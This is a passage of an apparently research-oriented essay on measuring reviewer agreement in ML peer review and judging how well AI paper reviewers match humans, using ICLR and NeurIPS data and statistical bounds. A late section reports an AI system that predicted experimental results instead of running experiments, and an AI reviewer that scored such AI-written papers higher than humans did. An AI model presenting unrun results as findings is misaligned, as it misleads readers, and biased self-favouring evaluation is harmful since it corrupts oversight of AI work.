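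Carelessness is a less plausible explanation when the people disagreeing wrote the papers. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked NeurIPS 2021 authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. They told authors not to discuss their answers and promised that co-authors would not see them. When two people had written the same two papers together and each ranked one above the other, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

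Authors disagreed with the conference about as often. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher in 34% of cases. Authors also seem to distinguish between a paper's merit and its appeal to reviewers. In 7.4% of comparisons, the author gave the paper they considered better a lower chance of acceptance.

Rastogi and colleagues argue that if papers had a true quality, their authors would probably know it best, at least well enough to rank their own work. They conclude that ranking papers objectively may be very hard or impossible. The result also undermines a proposal to use authors' rankings as a gold standard for correcting reviewers' scores, because co-authors would often rank the same papers differently.

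I wouldn't go quite as far as "impossible" on this evidence.

 

Co-authors may each favour the paper they worked on most, and many pairs of papers may be so close in quality that their order hardly matters. Also, only about a third of the requested rankings came back. But the co-authors who disagreed had not skimmed the papers or misunderstood the method, so better-prepared reviewers would probably still disagree fairly often.

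### The same score in different fields

Standards can also differ between research communities. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into topics and compared papers with the same average score. Among 2026 papers scoring around 5.0, the median difference in acceptance rate across all pairs of topics was 6.2 percentage points. The difference between topics at the 90th and 10th percentiles of acceptance rate was 15.3 points.

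Among papers scoring about 5.0, with all six years pooled, the average acceptance rate was 52.6% for the five most favoured topics and 6.6% for the five least favoured. Xu and colleagues warn that this eightfold ratio between the extremes isn't typical.

Chance probably explains much of the ordinary gaps between topics. If a topic has 75 papers at a given score and a true acceptance rate of 30%, its observed rate will typically vary by about five points through luck alone. Xu and colleagues' combined test, which controls for score and year, suggests that topic makes a real difference (p = 0.018), but the evidence is not overwhelming for such a large dataset.

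The records don't show why topic matters. Reviewers in some fields may score more generously, and area chairs may correct for it. Area chairs may also use information in the written reviews that the scores don't capture. If generosity is the reason, extra reviewers from the same field would share that generosity, and an AI reviewer that predicted their scores perfectly would have learned it too.

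### Two reviewers rarely make the same criticism

It is hard to tell from scores whether reviewers noticed the same problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* splits reviews of 82 papers into individual criticisms and compares them directly. The researchers paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper, and counted a match when both were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. An AI model did the matching because there were 65,704 pairs. It agreed with human labels on 92.7% of a test set, and the researchers adjusted the results for its errors.

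Only 3.1% of the pairs of criticisms from two human reviewers matched, compared with 21.0% of the pairs from two AI reviewers. (The detailed results give 3.4% and 20.9%.) One human reviewer made 25.8% of the criticisms that another made. This figure is much higher than 3.1% because it counts individual criticisms rather than pairs. Two reviews with nine criticisms each form 81 pairs, so even if the reviews were identical, only nine pairs, or 11%, would match.

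The average human review contained 8.8 criticisms. If each has a 3.4% chance of matching a given criticism by another reviewer, the chance that at least one of them matches is

1 − (1 − 0.034)^8.8 ≈ 0.26

This is almost exactly the reported 25.8%, although the calculation assumes that matches are independent and that every review has the average length.

The same arithmetic makes the gap between humans and AIs look smaller. The AI reviewers averaged 4.2 criticisms, with a limit of five, and shorter reviews produce a higher percentage of matching pairs. Two identical reviews with four criticisms each would match on four of 16 pairs, or 25%. By the formula above, one AI reviewer would make roughly 63% of another's criticisms, which is about two and a half times the human figure rather than six times. All three AI reviewers also had the same instructions to pick the most significant problems,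 which may have increased their overlap.

Most of the criticisms that only one human made were probably correct. Experts judged 92% of the criticisms by each paper's best-rated human reviewer to be correct, and 79% of those by the lowest-rated one. Papers have more problems than one reviewer mentions. If all problems were equally easy to notice, an overlap of 25.8% would imply about 8.8 / 0.258 ≈ 34 possible criticisms per paper. The real number is probably higher, because two reviewers are more likely to both notice the obvious ones.

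People and AIs also criticise different things in the same part of a paper. A single AI reviewer criticised the same part as a human reviewer for 64.2% of the human's criticisms, but it made the same criticism only 27.1% of the time. Of the AIs' criticisms, 26% were ones that no human reviewer made. Experts judged 82% of these to be correct, so it would usually be a mistake to count a criticism as wrong because no human had made it.

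### Agreement can rise while judgment gets worse

It is easy to make reviewers agree if the quality of their decisions doesn't matter. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept the papers with the most references, which would make their decisions perfectly consistent but not very good. Cortes and Lawrence even see some value in inconsistent errors, since consistent ones could shut out the same kind of paper every time.

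A simulation of ICLR by Arbuzov and colleagues shows how this could happen. After authors respond, reviewers who change their ratings nearly always raise them. In 2025, reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%, and the ratings furthest below those of the other reviewers were the most likely to go up. The correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33.

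Arbuzov and colleagues simulated what this alignment would do if reviewers had learned nothing new about the papers. They generated first-round ratings, then changed each one the way real reviewers with a similar starting position had changed theirs. They counted a paper as belonging on the accepted list if it was in the top 32% by quality, which here means the judgment that independent reviewers share.

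| ICLR year | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accepted papers that belonged, before | Accepted papers that belonged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 62.8% | 59.6% |
| 2025 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 61.3% | 57.7% |

When reviewers raised low ratings to match the others, they agreed more but the accepted list got worse, because the low ratings had contained some information about the papers. The number of places is fixed, so each paper added to the list displaced another. About a third of the added papers belonged there, compared with half of those they replaced.

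Real rebuttals can correct misunderstandings, so ICLR's discussions may well have improved its decisions. Neither the ratings nor the rise in agreement can show whether they did.

AI reviewers may agree for similarly poor reasons. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. For 60 ICLR 2026 papers, reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811 when written by humans and 0.882 when written by AI. The gap was wider, relative to the spread between papers, when they compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions.

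AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human reviews of different papers, with an average similarity of 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.470 for humans. Some of this is just style, which the measure also picks up, but the AI reviewers also reused stock questions. Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers included the words "how does the method handle", while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. If two AI reviewers ask nearly every author the same question, their agreement is very weak evidence about any particular paper.

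Groups of people can also be consistent without measuring the right thing. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had an AI judge rate 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Depending on the criterion, the AI judge's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' averages, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

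Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, and the five-person average had a reliability of about 0.83, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts' average was also reliable, at 0.71 to 0.96, but it predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the AI judge did. The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on the news article and hardly at all on which system wrote the summary, so they were of little use for comparing the systems.

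Narayanan does not establish why the panels differed or whether the experts were right. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts rated everything twice and could see one another's first ratings the second time. Rating a news summary is also much easier than reviewing a paper. But hiring more crowdworkers would have made their average even more reliable, and its correlation with the experts' ratings would still have been close to zero.

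## What does it show when an AI reviewer's scores match human scores?

The easiest way to test an AI reviewer is to compare its scores on old submissions with those of the human reviewers. Anyone can do this with ICLR papers, because ICLR publishes its reviews and decisions. Most claims that an AI reviewer is as good as a human one rest on this kind of comparison. The published correlations range from about zero to about 0.6. To interpret them, we need to know how well a perfect reviewer and another human reviewer would each have done on the same papers.

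### How high could the correlation go?

Random error in either of two measurements lowers the correlation between them, which statisticians call attenuation. Split two reviewers' scores into parts:

X = T + e

Y = U + f

T and U are the parts that depend on the paper, and e and f are everything else. For a human reviewer, "everything else" includes honest opinions that no other reviewer shares, as well as mistakes. If e and f are unrelated to each other and to the paper, the two scores rise and fall together only because of T and U, so cov(X, Y) = cov(T, U). But e and f still spread the scores out. Reliability, R, is the paper's share of the variance, so the standard deviation of X is that of T divided by √R(X), and likewise for Y. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

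observed correlation = true correlation × √(R(X) × R(Y))

Bornmann and colleagues found an average single-review reliability of 0.34 for journals. At that reliability, the scores of two human reviewers correlate at √(0.34 × 0.34) = 0.34. A perfect reviewer, whose scores contain exactly what human reviewers share and nothing else, has a reliability of 1 and a true correlation of 1, but its observed correlation with one human is only √0.34, or about 0.58. So an AI reviewer that correlates at 0.34 with a human is doing as well as another human would, and one that correlates at 0.50 is doing much better, even though 0.50 sounds mediocre.

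Many studies compare the AI with the average of several human reviews, which is less noisy. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging three reviews raises a reliability of 0.34 to 0.61, and a reliability of 0.19 (the latest first-round figure for ICLR) to 0.41. All the correlations go up accordingly:

| Expected correlation | Single-review reliability 0.34 | Single-review reliability 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
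| Perfect reviewer with one human | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| One human with another human | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Perfect reviewer with the average of three humans | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| One human with the average of three others | 0.45 | 0.28 |

As the table shows, a perfect reviewer would agree with each human more than the humans agree with each other, because only one of the two scores would contain error. The agreement between humans is therefore not the most that an AI could achieve, though people sometimes treat it that way.

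The same holds when the test is to pick the better of two papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that independent reviewers agree on which paper is better 61.0% of the time, leaving out ties, and uses this figure instead of 100% as a realistic reference for an AI model. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two reviewers whose scores correlate at r will agree on a pair with probability

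1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

An agreement of 61.0% then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. A perfect reviewer would correlate at 0.58 with a human and agree with them on about 70% of pairs. That leaves a fair amount of room above the human figure, about 9 points, but much less than the 39 points between 61% and 100%.

### Comparing an AI and a human with the same third reviewer

Suppose an AI and two humans, B and C, score the same papers independently. C's scores serve as the yardstick for the other two. Let a be the AI's correlation with the judgment that human reviewers share. B's correlation with that judgment is √R. C's errors multiply both by the same factor:

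AI with C = a × √R

B with C = √R × √R = R

Whichever of the AI and B is closer to the shared judgment will therefore correlate more with C, however noisy C is. If R is 0.34 and the AI correlates with C at 0.40, then a is 0.40 / 0.58, or 0.69, compared with 0.58 for B, so the AI is a better judge than B of what reviewers have in common.

So low agreement between humans doesn't prevent the comparison. It does make the comparison expensive, because it squeezes the two correlations together. To work out the cost, statisticians convert each correlation with Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which turns 0.40 into 0.424 and 0.34 into 0.354. Treating the two correlations as independent, the number of papers needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is about

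n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.424 − 0.354)² ≈ 3,200

Scoring the same papers against the same third reviewer reduces the number of papers needed to about 2,100, because the two correlations then share some of the same chance error. If the two correlations are independent, using the average of three reviewers as the yardstick reduces the number to about 1,400. With a reliability of 0.19 and a single reviewer as the yardstick, detecting the same proportional advantage for an AI would take about 13,000 papers. A conference such as ICLR, which had 40,458 reviewed papers for 2027, could still run a test that large, but most published tests have used far fewer papers.

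The closest test to this design evaluated the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an online tool that searches for related work before it writes a review. In *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, Jiang and Ng had it rate ICLR 2025 submissions on seven dimensions, such as originality and the soundness of the experiments. They used 150 papers to fit weights that combine these ratings into a human-like score, then tested the result on 147 others. The AI's score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers.

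This is a like-for-like comparison, and the AI matched the humans. But 147 papers is a very small sample. If each paper contributed one human score, the 95% interval around 0.42 would run from about 0.28 to 0.54, so the AI could be considerably worse or better than a human reviewer. Jiang and Ng conclude that the tool "is approaching human-level performance", which is reasonable as a rough description of the scores.

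The comparison probably favored the human reviewers. Their correlation of 0.41 is close to Huang's estimate for ICLR's final ratings that year (0.43) and nearly twice the first-round estimate of 0.22. If Jiang and Ng used final ratings, part of the humans' agreement came from discussion, which the AI didn't take part in. The AI might have had the higher correlation if they had used first-round ratings.

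A finding of "no difference" may also reflect disagreement among the experts who set the standard. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when experts are split on a question, a real expert scores barely better than someone guessing at random. If three in five experts favour one of two answers and the answer key records the majority view, another expert will match the key about 60% of the time and a random guesser 50%. On a test with enough such questions, strong and weak performers get similar scores.

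Elangovan and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the answer key, and three others took the test along with several AI models. The result was clearest for spotting medical devices in the image. Where the five radiologists all agreed, the other three scored 0.98 on F1 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), more than 0.22 above both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Where the five were split three to two, the other radiologists fell to 0.72, while the models stayed at about 0.76 and so appeared slightly better. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement. For AI reviewers, this would mean first checking that the AI is right about the papers on which all the human reviewers agreed. An AI reviewer could match humans overall but fail to reject papers that every human rejected, and the overall correlation would not show this.

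### A larger sample does not remove a shared bias

Some of the judgment that human reviewers share may be prejudice. Suppose again that the reliability of a human score is 0.34, but that only half of the shared part is the paper's merit. The other half is a liking for fashionable topics, which has nothing to do with merit. The formulas then give these results:

| Reviewer | Correlation with merit | Correlation with one human |
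|---|---|---|
| A human | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| AI that measures merit perfectly and ignores fashion | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| AI that measures fashion perfectly and ignores merit | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| AI that reproduces both | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The AI whose scores contain no information about merit beats the human and ties with the AI that measures merit perfectly. The AI that copies the reviewers' bias in full ranks first. Using a million papers would make the correlations very precise, but the ranking would be just as wrong. The invented numbers exaggerate the problem. Nobody knows how much of what reviewers share is bias, and a comparison with human scores can't reveal it.

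In a sample of 60 papers, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores, which they call weak. Two human reviewers correlated at only 0.14 in the same sample (and 0.18 across all of ICLR 2026), so the AI reviewers agreed with humans about as much as humans agreed with each other. GPT-5.1 was apparently better, at 0.26, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly worse, at 0.12. Even a perfect reviewer would have correlated with one human at only √0.14, or 0.37. Baumann and colleagues advise caution about such a small sample, and their paper's case against AI reviewers doesn't depend on the 0.15 correlation.

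The more troubling number is the correlation of 0.49 between the two AIs. If GPT and Claude had only the human reviewers' shared judgment in common, the attenuation formula would predict a correlation of

(GPT with human × Claude with human) / (human with human) = (0.26 × 0.12) / 0.14 ≈ 0.22

The actual figure is more than twice as high, so more than half of what the two models agree on seems to be something human reviewers don't agree on. The scores are consistent with either a shared error, such as a bias toward polished prose, or a real merit or flaw that both models detect and people overlook.

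### One reviewer or an average of several?

*The AI Scientist* (2024) made the first widely noticed claim that an AI reviewer agrees with humans better than they agree among themselves. The paper describes a system by the company Sakana AI that generates machine-learning papers and then reviews them, and it reports a test of the GPT-4o-based reviewer on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. The AI's scores correlated at 0.18 with the average of each paper's human scores, while the scores of pairs of individual human reviewers correlated at 0.14. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the first uses averaged human scores and the second uses individual ones.

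An average is easier to match than an individual. With about four reviewers per paper and a single-review reliability of 0.14, one more human would correlate with the average at

0.14 × √(4 / (1 + 3 × 0.14)) ≈ 0.23

The AI's 0.18 is below that. Converted the other way, 0.18 with the average corresponds to about 0.11 with one reviewer, compared with 0.14 between two humans. With 500 papers, this difference is well within the margin of error, so the AI may have been as good as a human reviewer, but the data are not evidence that it was better.

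The same conversion explains why a tool can seem to have improved without changing. *AppliedScientist* (2026) tested the Stanford reviewer on 650 ICLR papers and found a rank correlation of 0.51 with the average human rating. Jiang and Ng's 0.42 was with a single reviewer, and would convert to 0.54 to 0.56 against an average of three or four. The 0.51 is therefore a slightly worse result than the 0.42, though on a different set of papers.

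In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), one of three language models correlated at 0.62 with the average human score and another at about zero, on the same 50 ICLR papers. A single human reviewer would probably reach about 0.5. With only 50 papers, the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from 0.41 to 0.77, so even this model isn't clearly better than a human on this measure. But the difference between the two models is much too large to be luck, which is a reason to distrust any general statement about how well "AI" agrees with reviewers.

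### Matching verdicts by rejecting everything

Raw agreement on accept and reject verdicts is harder to interpret than a correlation, because conferences reject most papers. At NeurIPS 2021, two committees reviewed the same 882 papers and agreed on 77.0% of them. A program that rejected every paper would have done as well as a second committee by this measure, matching one committee on 676 papers (76.6%) and the other on 687 (77.9%).

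*The AI Scientist* compares its AI reviewer's accuracy with that of human reviewers, but the comparison tells us almost nothing because the two figures come from samples with different acceptance rates. The AI's verdict matched ICLR's decision on 70% of papers, compared with 73% for humans at NeurIPS. The 73% appears to come from the 764 papers that two committees reviewed and authors had not withdrawn, of which the committees agreed on 561. Rejecting all 764 would have matched one committee's decisions 73% of the time and the other's 74%, so the human figure is no better than rejecting everything. The AI's 70% is clearly better than rejecting everything in the ICLR sample, which would have matched only 59% of decisions because more of those papers were accepted.

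*The AI Scientist* also reports "superhuman" F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of the papers the AI accepts that the conference also accepted) with recall (the share of the conference's accepted papers that the AI accepts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that rejects everything gets an F1 of 0, but generous reviewers score well. The AI reviewer's F1 was 0.57, compared with 0.49 for the NeurIPS committees. With no adjustment to its threshold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted every paper that ICLR had accepted and 95% of those ICLR had rejected. Its F1 was 0.55, which is also above the committees' score, so a reviewer that accepts nearly everything would count as "superhuman" by this measure.

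The 70% accuracy and the F1 of 0.57 also come from different versions of the reviewer. When GPT-4o gave its own verdicts, its accuracy was 70%, but it missed 76% of the accepted papers and its F1 was 0.37. When it accepted every paper it scored 6 or higher, its F1 rose to 0.57 and its accuracy fell to 66%.

A newer version of the system appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe a reviewer based on OpenAI's o4-mini that writes five reviews of each paper and then makes a decision in the role of an area chair. Sakana AI announced that it "matches human performance". The results, with a rule that rejects everything for comparison, were:

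| | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 committees | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| AI reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Reject everything, same papers | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| AI reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Reject everything, same papers | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The papers from 2025 matter most, because they appeared after the model's training data ends, so it can't have memorised their fate.

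Most of the AI's lead on F1 comes from the mix of papers. About 35% of the older ICLR papers and 44% of the 2025 ones were accepted, compared with 26% at NeurIPS (again without withdrawals). Accepting every paper would have given an F1 of 0.52 on the older sample and 0.61 on the 2025 sample, both above the committees' 0.49. If the AI made errors at the same rates on the NeurIPS mix, its F1 would drop to about 0.54 or 0.51, only a little above the committees'.

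Balanced accuracy is the fairest of the three measures. It averages the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so accepting everything or rejecting everything scores only 0.50. The AI matches the committees on this measure, which is more impressive than Lu and colleagues' phrase "human reviewers" suggests, because the comparison is with whole committees rather than single reviewers. But the AI accepts a larger share of papers. It accepted 83% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and about half of those that ICLR had rejected (45% of the older ones and 52% of those from 2025). A NeurIPS committee accepted 48% of the papers that the other committee had accepted and 17% of those it had rejected. The AI would have accepted about two-thirds of the papers in the 2025 sample, so a conference with room for one in three would have to select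 papers by the AI's scores instead of its verdicts.

The AI was also judged against ICLR's decisions, while the humans were judged against other NeurIPS committees. If one conference decides less consistently than the other, whoever is judged against it will look worse. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the papers differ, but call it the only possible one, since only ICLR releases all its decisions and NeurIPS 2021 is the only modern two-committee experiment. That seems too pessimistic, because ICLR also publishes several reviews of each paper. Lu and colleagues could have compared the AI and one human reviewer with a second human on the same papers, as Jiang and Ng did.

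### Predicting decisions that the human scores helped to make

Another common test compares how well AI and human scores predict which papers the conference accepts. The usual measure is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.50. In Jiang and Ng's test, the AI's score had an AUC of 0.75 and one human reviewer's score had an AUC of 0.84.

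They point out that this isn't a fair comparison, because the area chair saw the human score when making the decision. The size of this advantage is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a conference simply accepts the top 32% of papers by the average of four reviews, and that any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.41. The correlation of one of those four scores with the average is

√((1 + 3 × 0.41) / 4) ≈ 0.75

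A fifth reviewer who is equally good, but whose score doesn't count, correlates with that average at 0.41 / 0.75, or about 0.55. If scores are normally distributed, correlations of 0.75 and 0.55 translate into AUCs of about 0.86 and 0.76. Jiang and Ng's figures were 0.84 for the human and 0.75 for the AI. The whole gap is about what one would expect if the two were equally good and only the human's score counted.

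Baumann and colleagues make a similar comparison on a much larger scale and draw a stronger conclusion. Among 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review, the average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average AI score. They interpret this gap as a measurable drawback of relying on AI reviews.

In this case the AI scores counted too. They came from ordinary ICLR reviews that Pangram's detector classified as fully AI-generated, and the area chairs saw them along with the other reviews. ICLR papers had almost four reviews on average, and about one review in five was AI-generated, so a typical paper in this comparison probably had more human reviews than AI ones. If a paper has three human reviews and one AI review, all equally good, and the reliability of a single review is 0.34, the human average will correlate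 with the overall average at 0.95, and the AI score will correlate with it at 0.71.

An appendix to the same paper gives a better-matched comparison, using the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind. The AUC was 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores, which narrows the gap from 0.112 to 0.047. The 95% intervals don't overlap, so human scores probably did predict the decisions better. They weren't necessarily better scores, though. Area chairs may have recognised some reviews as AI-written and ignored them, which would lower the AI AUC even if the scores were good. Some of the scores counted as AI scores may also have been chosen by reviewers who had a model write only the text.

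A cleaner test would compare how well each score predicts a decision that neither score influenced. The NeurIPS experiment could be used to compare how well an AI reviewer and committee A each predict committee B's verdicts.

### Which papers are in the test?

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) reports what may be the best result of this kind. In its system, a panel of AI reviewers with different personas (such as a theorist, an empiricist and a stern critic) reviews a paper, and another AI acts as area chair. On 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025, the system's verdicts matched the official decision 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The human reviewers, unlike the AI, had a say in those decisions, so a gap of only two points would be remarkable.

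The choice of papers makes it less so. Sahu and colleagues included every oral and spotlight from the conference but only a tenth or so of the ordinary posters. Orals and spotlights make up two-thirds of the accepted papers in their sample, compared with 16% of all the papers that ICLR accepted. The sample therefore has far fewer accepted papers near the borderline, where reviewers and area chairs disagree most, and almost any competent reviewer would score higher on it than on a normal batch of submissions. (Rejecting everything would have scored 55%.)

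The 81.8% is also the highest score among several versions. The three most accurate personas scored about 70% to 72% on their own, and other ways of combining the panel scored between 61% and 75%. Some of the best version's seven-point lead is likely to be luck, because the same papers were used both to compare the versions and to measure that lead.

Leaving out papers with middling scores raises correlations as well as accuracy. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) checked the AI reviewer in its simulation of academic publishing on 50 rejected ICLR papers with scores from 1 to 4 and 50 accepted ones with scores from 6 to 9. GPT-5.5 matched 80% of the decisions and correlated at 0.53 with human scores, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 78% and correlated at 0.59. If selection doubles the variance in paper quality, a reliability of 0.34 becomes 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.66), or 0.51, even if nobody reviews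 more carefully. Human reviewers would also agree more on these papers, but the validation doesn't include a figure for agreement between humans on the same sample.

After the validation, Li and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer papers written by an AI system on the same topics as the human ones. It scored the AI-written papers significantly higher, but human readers did not share the preference. The AI system had predicted its results instead of running experiments, with the predicted improvements capped at the size of those in the matching human paper.

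Testing on human-written papers alone could not have revealed this bias, because it only appears when the reviewer scores both human-written and AI-written papers. Lu and colleagues left the same gap when they validated their reviewer on ICLR submissions and then used it to score the AI Scientist's own papers. They reported that the quality of these papers rises steadily with newer models. The trend may well be real, but a reviewer that favors the way newer models write would also produce it, and 66% balanced accuracy on conference submissions can't rule that out.

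## Can human labels alone certify a reviewer that is better than humans?

An AI reviewer that was better than humans would sometimes disagree with them and be right, but a test that uses human verdicts as the answer key would count each of those cases as a mistake. Comparing the AI and a human with the same third reviewer only shows which is closer to the judgment that reviewers share, and that judgment may be wrong. However, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, argue that human labels can prove an AI more accurate than the people who supplied them, given two assumptions about how people and the AI make errors.

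### Two bounds and the gap between them

Suppose that K annotators (people who label items) sort the same items into categories, and that every item has a correct label that nobody has seen. The first theorem puts an upper limit, U, on the annotators' average accuracy:

average human accuracy ≤ U = √(average agreement over all K² pairs)

The idea is that people who often disagree can't all be right most of the time. The theorem assumes that annotator i is at least as likely to be right when annotator j is right as in general. This is plausible, because an item that is easy for one person tends to be easy for others. For the proof, note that two annotators who are both right must agree, so

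P(i and j agree) ≥ P(both right) = P(i right, given j right) × P(j right) ≥ P(i right) × P(j right)

Averaging over all pairs turns the last expression into the square of the average accuracy, and taking the square root gives U.

The K² pairs include each annotator paired with themselves. These self-pairs always agree, which makes U too loose when there are few annotators. Xu, Walder and Xu therefore also use an approximate bound that leaves out the self-pairs. This bound is proven to hold if all annotators are equally accurate, but it can fail if some are much more accurate than others.

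The second theorem gives a lower limit, L, on the AI's accuracy, using a reference label such as the annotators' majority vote:

L = P(AI matches the reference) ≤ AI accuracy

The AI's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the reference, assuming that when the reference is wrong, the AI is at least as likely to give the correct label as any particular wrong one. When the reference is right, a match means that the AI is right too. When the reference is wrong, a match means that the AI gave the same wrong label, which by assumption is no more likely than its giving the correct one. Counting the AI's correct answers instead of its matches in these cases therefore cannot lower the total, which then equals the AI's accuracy.

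If L is greater than U, the AI is more accurate than the average annotator. With a finite sample of N items, Xu, Walder and Xu allow for luck with Hoeffding's inequality, by which an observed agreement rate exceeds the true one by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²), and likewise for falling short. The AI earns a certificate if

L − t₁ ≥ √(U² + t₂)

and the confidence is at least 1 − exp(−2Nt₁²) − exp(−2Nt₂²).

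They checked the assumptions on tasks with known answers. In one, ten online workers picked the most common shape in each of 100 images and were right 54% of the time on average. When their combined answer was wrong, the weaker of two AI models was still right in 58% of cases, so the second assumption held. They then applied the method to 10,000 pairs of sentences that five annotators had labelled according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The approximate bound on the annotators' accuracy was 87.9% and the guaranteed bound was 90.4%. The best model matched the combined labels 91.9% of the time, which certified it as better than the annotators with 99.99% confidence under the approximate bound.

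### Three committees and a perfect AI

The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 agreed on 77% of papers. If the conference had used three committees and each pair had agreed at that rate, the guaranteed bound on their accuracy would be √((3 × 1 + 6 × 0.77) / 9), or 0.920, and the approximate bound would be √0.77, or 0.877. The approximate bound seems fair here because NeurIPS split the reviewers of each paper at random, which should make the committees equally accurate on average.

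If the reference is one typical committee, even a perfect AI can never be certified. It would match the committee exactly as often as the committee was right, so L would equal the committee's accuracy, and U is never below that.

To see how close it would come, assume that each committee is right with the same probability p on every paper, whether the paper deserves acceptance or rejection, and that the committees make their errors independently. Two committees agree when both are right or both are wrong:

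p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77, so p ≈ 0.867

A perfect AI would match one committee on 86.7% of papers, just short of the 87.7% it needs. The majority of three committees is right more often:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.952

So a perfect AI would match the majority on about 95% of papers, which is above both bounds:

| | Approximate bound | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the committees' accuracy | 0.877 | 0.920 |
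| Perfect AI's match with the majority of three | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Papers needed for 95% confidence | about 800 | about 4,300 |
| Lowest AI accuracy that any number of papers could certify | 0.918 | 0.965 |

The last row assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the committees' errors. An AI that was right on 90% of papers would be better than the committees, which are right on 86.7%, but the method could never show it.

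With 800 or 4,300 papers, a perfect AI would miss the certificate about half the time, because its observed score would fall below its average in half of all tests. But Hoeffding's inequality is very cautious. With the more common normal approximation, fewer than 100 papers would give a perfect AI an 80% chance of passing under the approximate bound, and fewer than 300 would under the guaranteed one. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that duplicating a tenth of the submissions increased the program committee's workload by about 10%, so a third committee for the same papers would bring the increase to about 20%. That is a lot of extra work but possible, and the assumptions are a bigger problem than the number of papers.

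### Hard papers, missed flaws and shared prejudice

The calculation spread the committees' errors evenly over all papers, but many of the real disagreements were over borderline ones. Some of those papers may have no correct verdict, in which case the theorems don't apply to them.

Certification is much harder when errors are concentrated on some of the papers, even if every paper has a correct verdict. Suppose that half the papers are so easy that every committee gets them right, so all the errors fall on the other half. For overall agreement to be 77%, each committee must be right on about 64% of the hard papers. The majority of three committees is then right on 71% of the hard papers, and a perfect AI matches it on only 85% of all papers, below the approximate bound of 87.7%. Five committees would fall just short of the bound, and seven would clear it. If 46% of the papers were coin flips,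 no number of committees would be enough.

These cases only prevent the method from certifying a good AI. The method can also certify a bad one, if the AI misses the same things as the reviewers. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of papers contain a serious flaw, that each committee has a 20% chance of finding it, and that no committee ever reports a flaw that isn't there. Two committees then agree on 90.4% of papers. An AI that never reports a flaw matches the majority of three committees on 96.9%, which is above both the approximate bound (95.1%) and the guaranteed one (96.7%). With enough papers, the method would certify this AI as better than the committees, even though it is right on 70% of papers and they are right on 76%.

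The second assumption fails here because the AI is always wrong when the majority is wrong. But the labels would be exactly the same if those papers were all sound and each committee raised a false alarm on a fifth of them. In that case, the AI would be perfect and its certificate would be correct. No statistical method that uses only the labels can distinguish these two situations, however many papers or committees there are.

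Xu, Walder and Xu call the second assumption mild, since even random guessing satisfies it, but they recommend collecting some correct labels to check it. In the published version (2023), they add that colluding annotators could break the assumptions. For paper reviews, checking the second assumption means finding papers on which the majority of reviewers was wrong, and an evaluator who could do that reliably would already know some of the correct labels.

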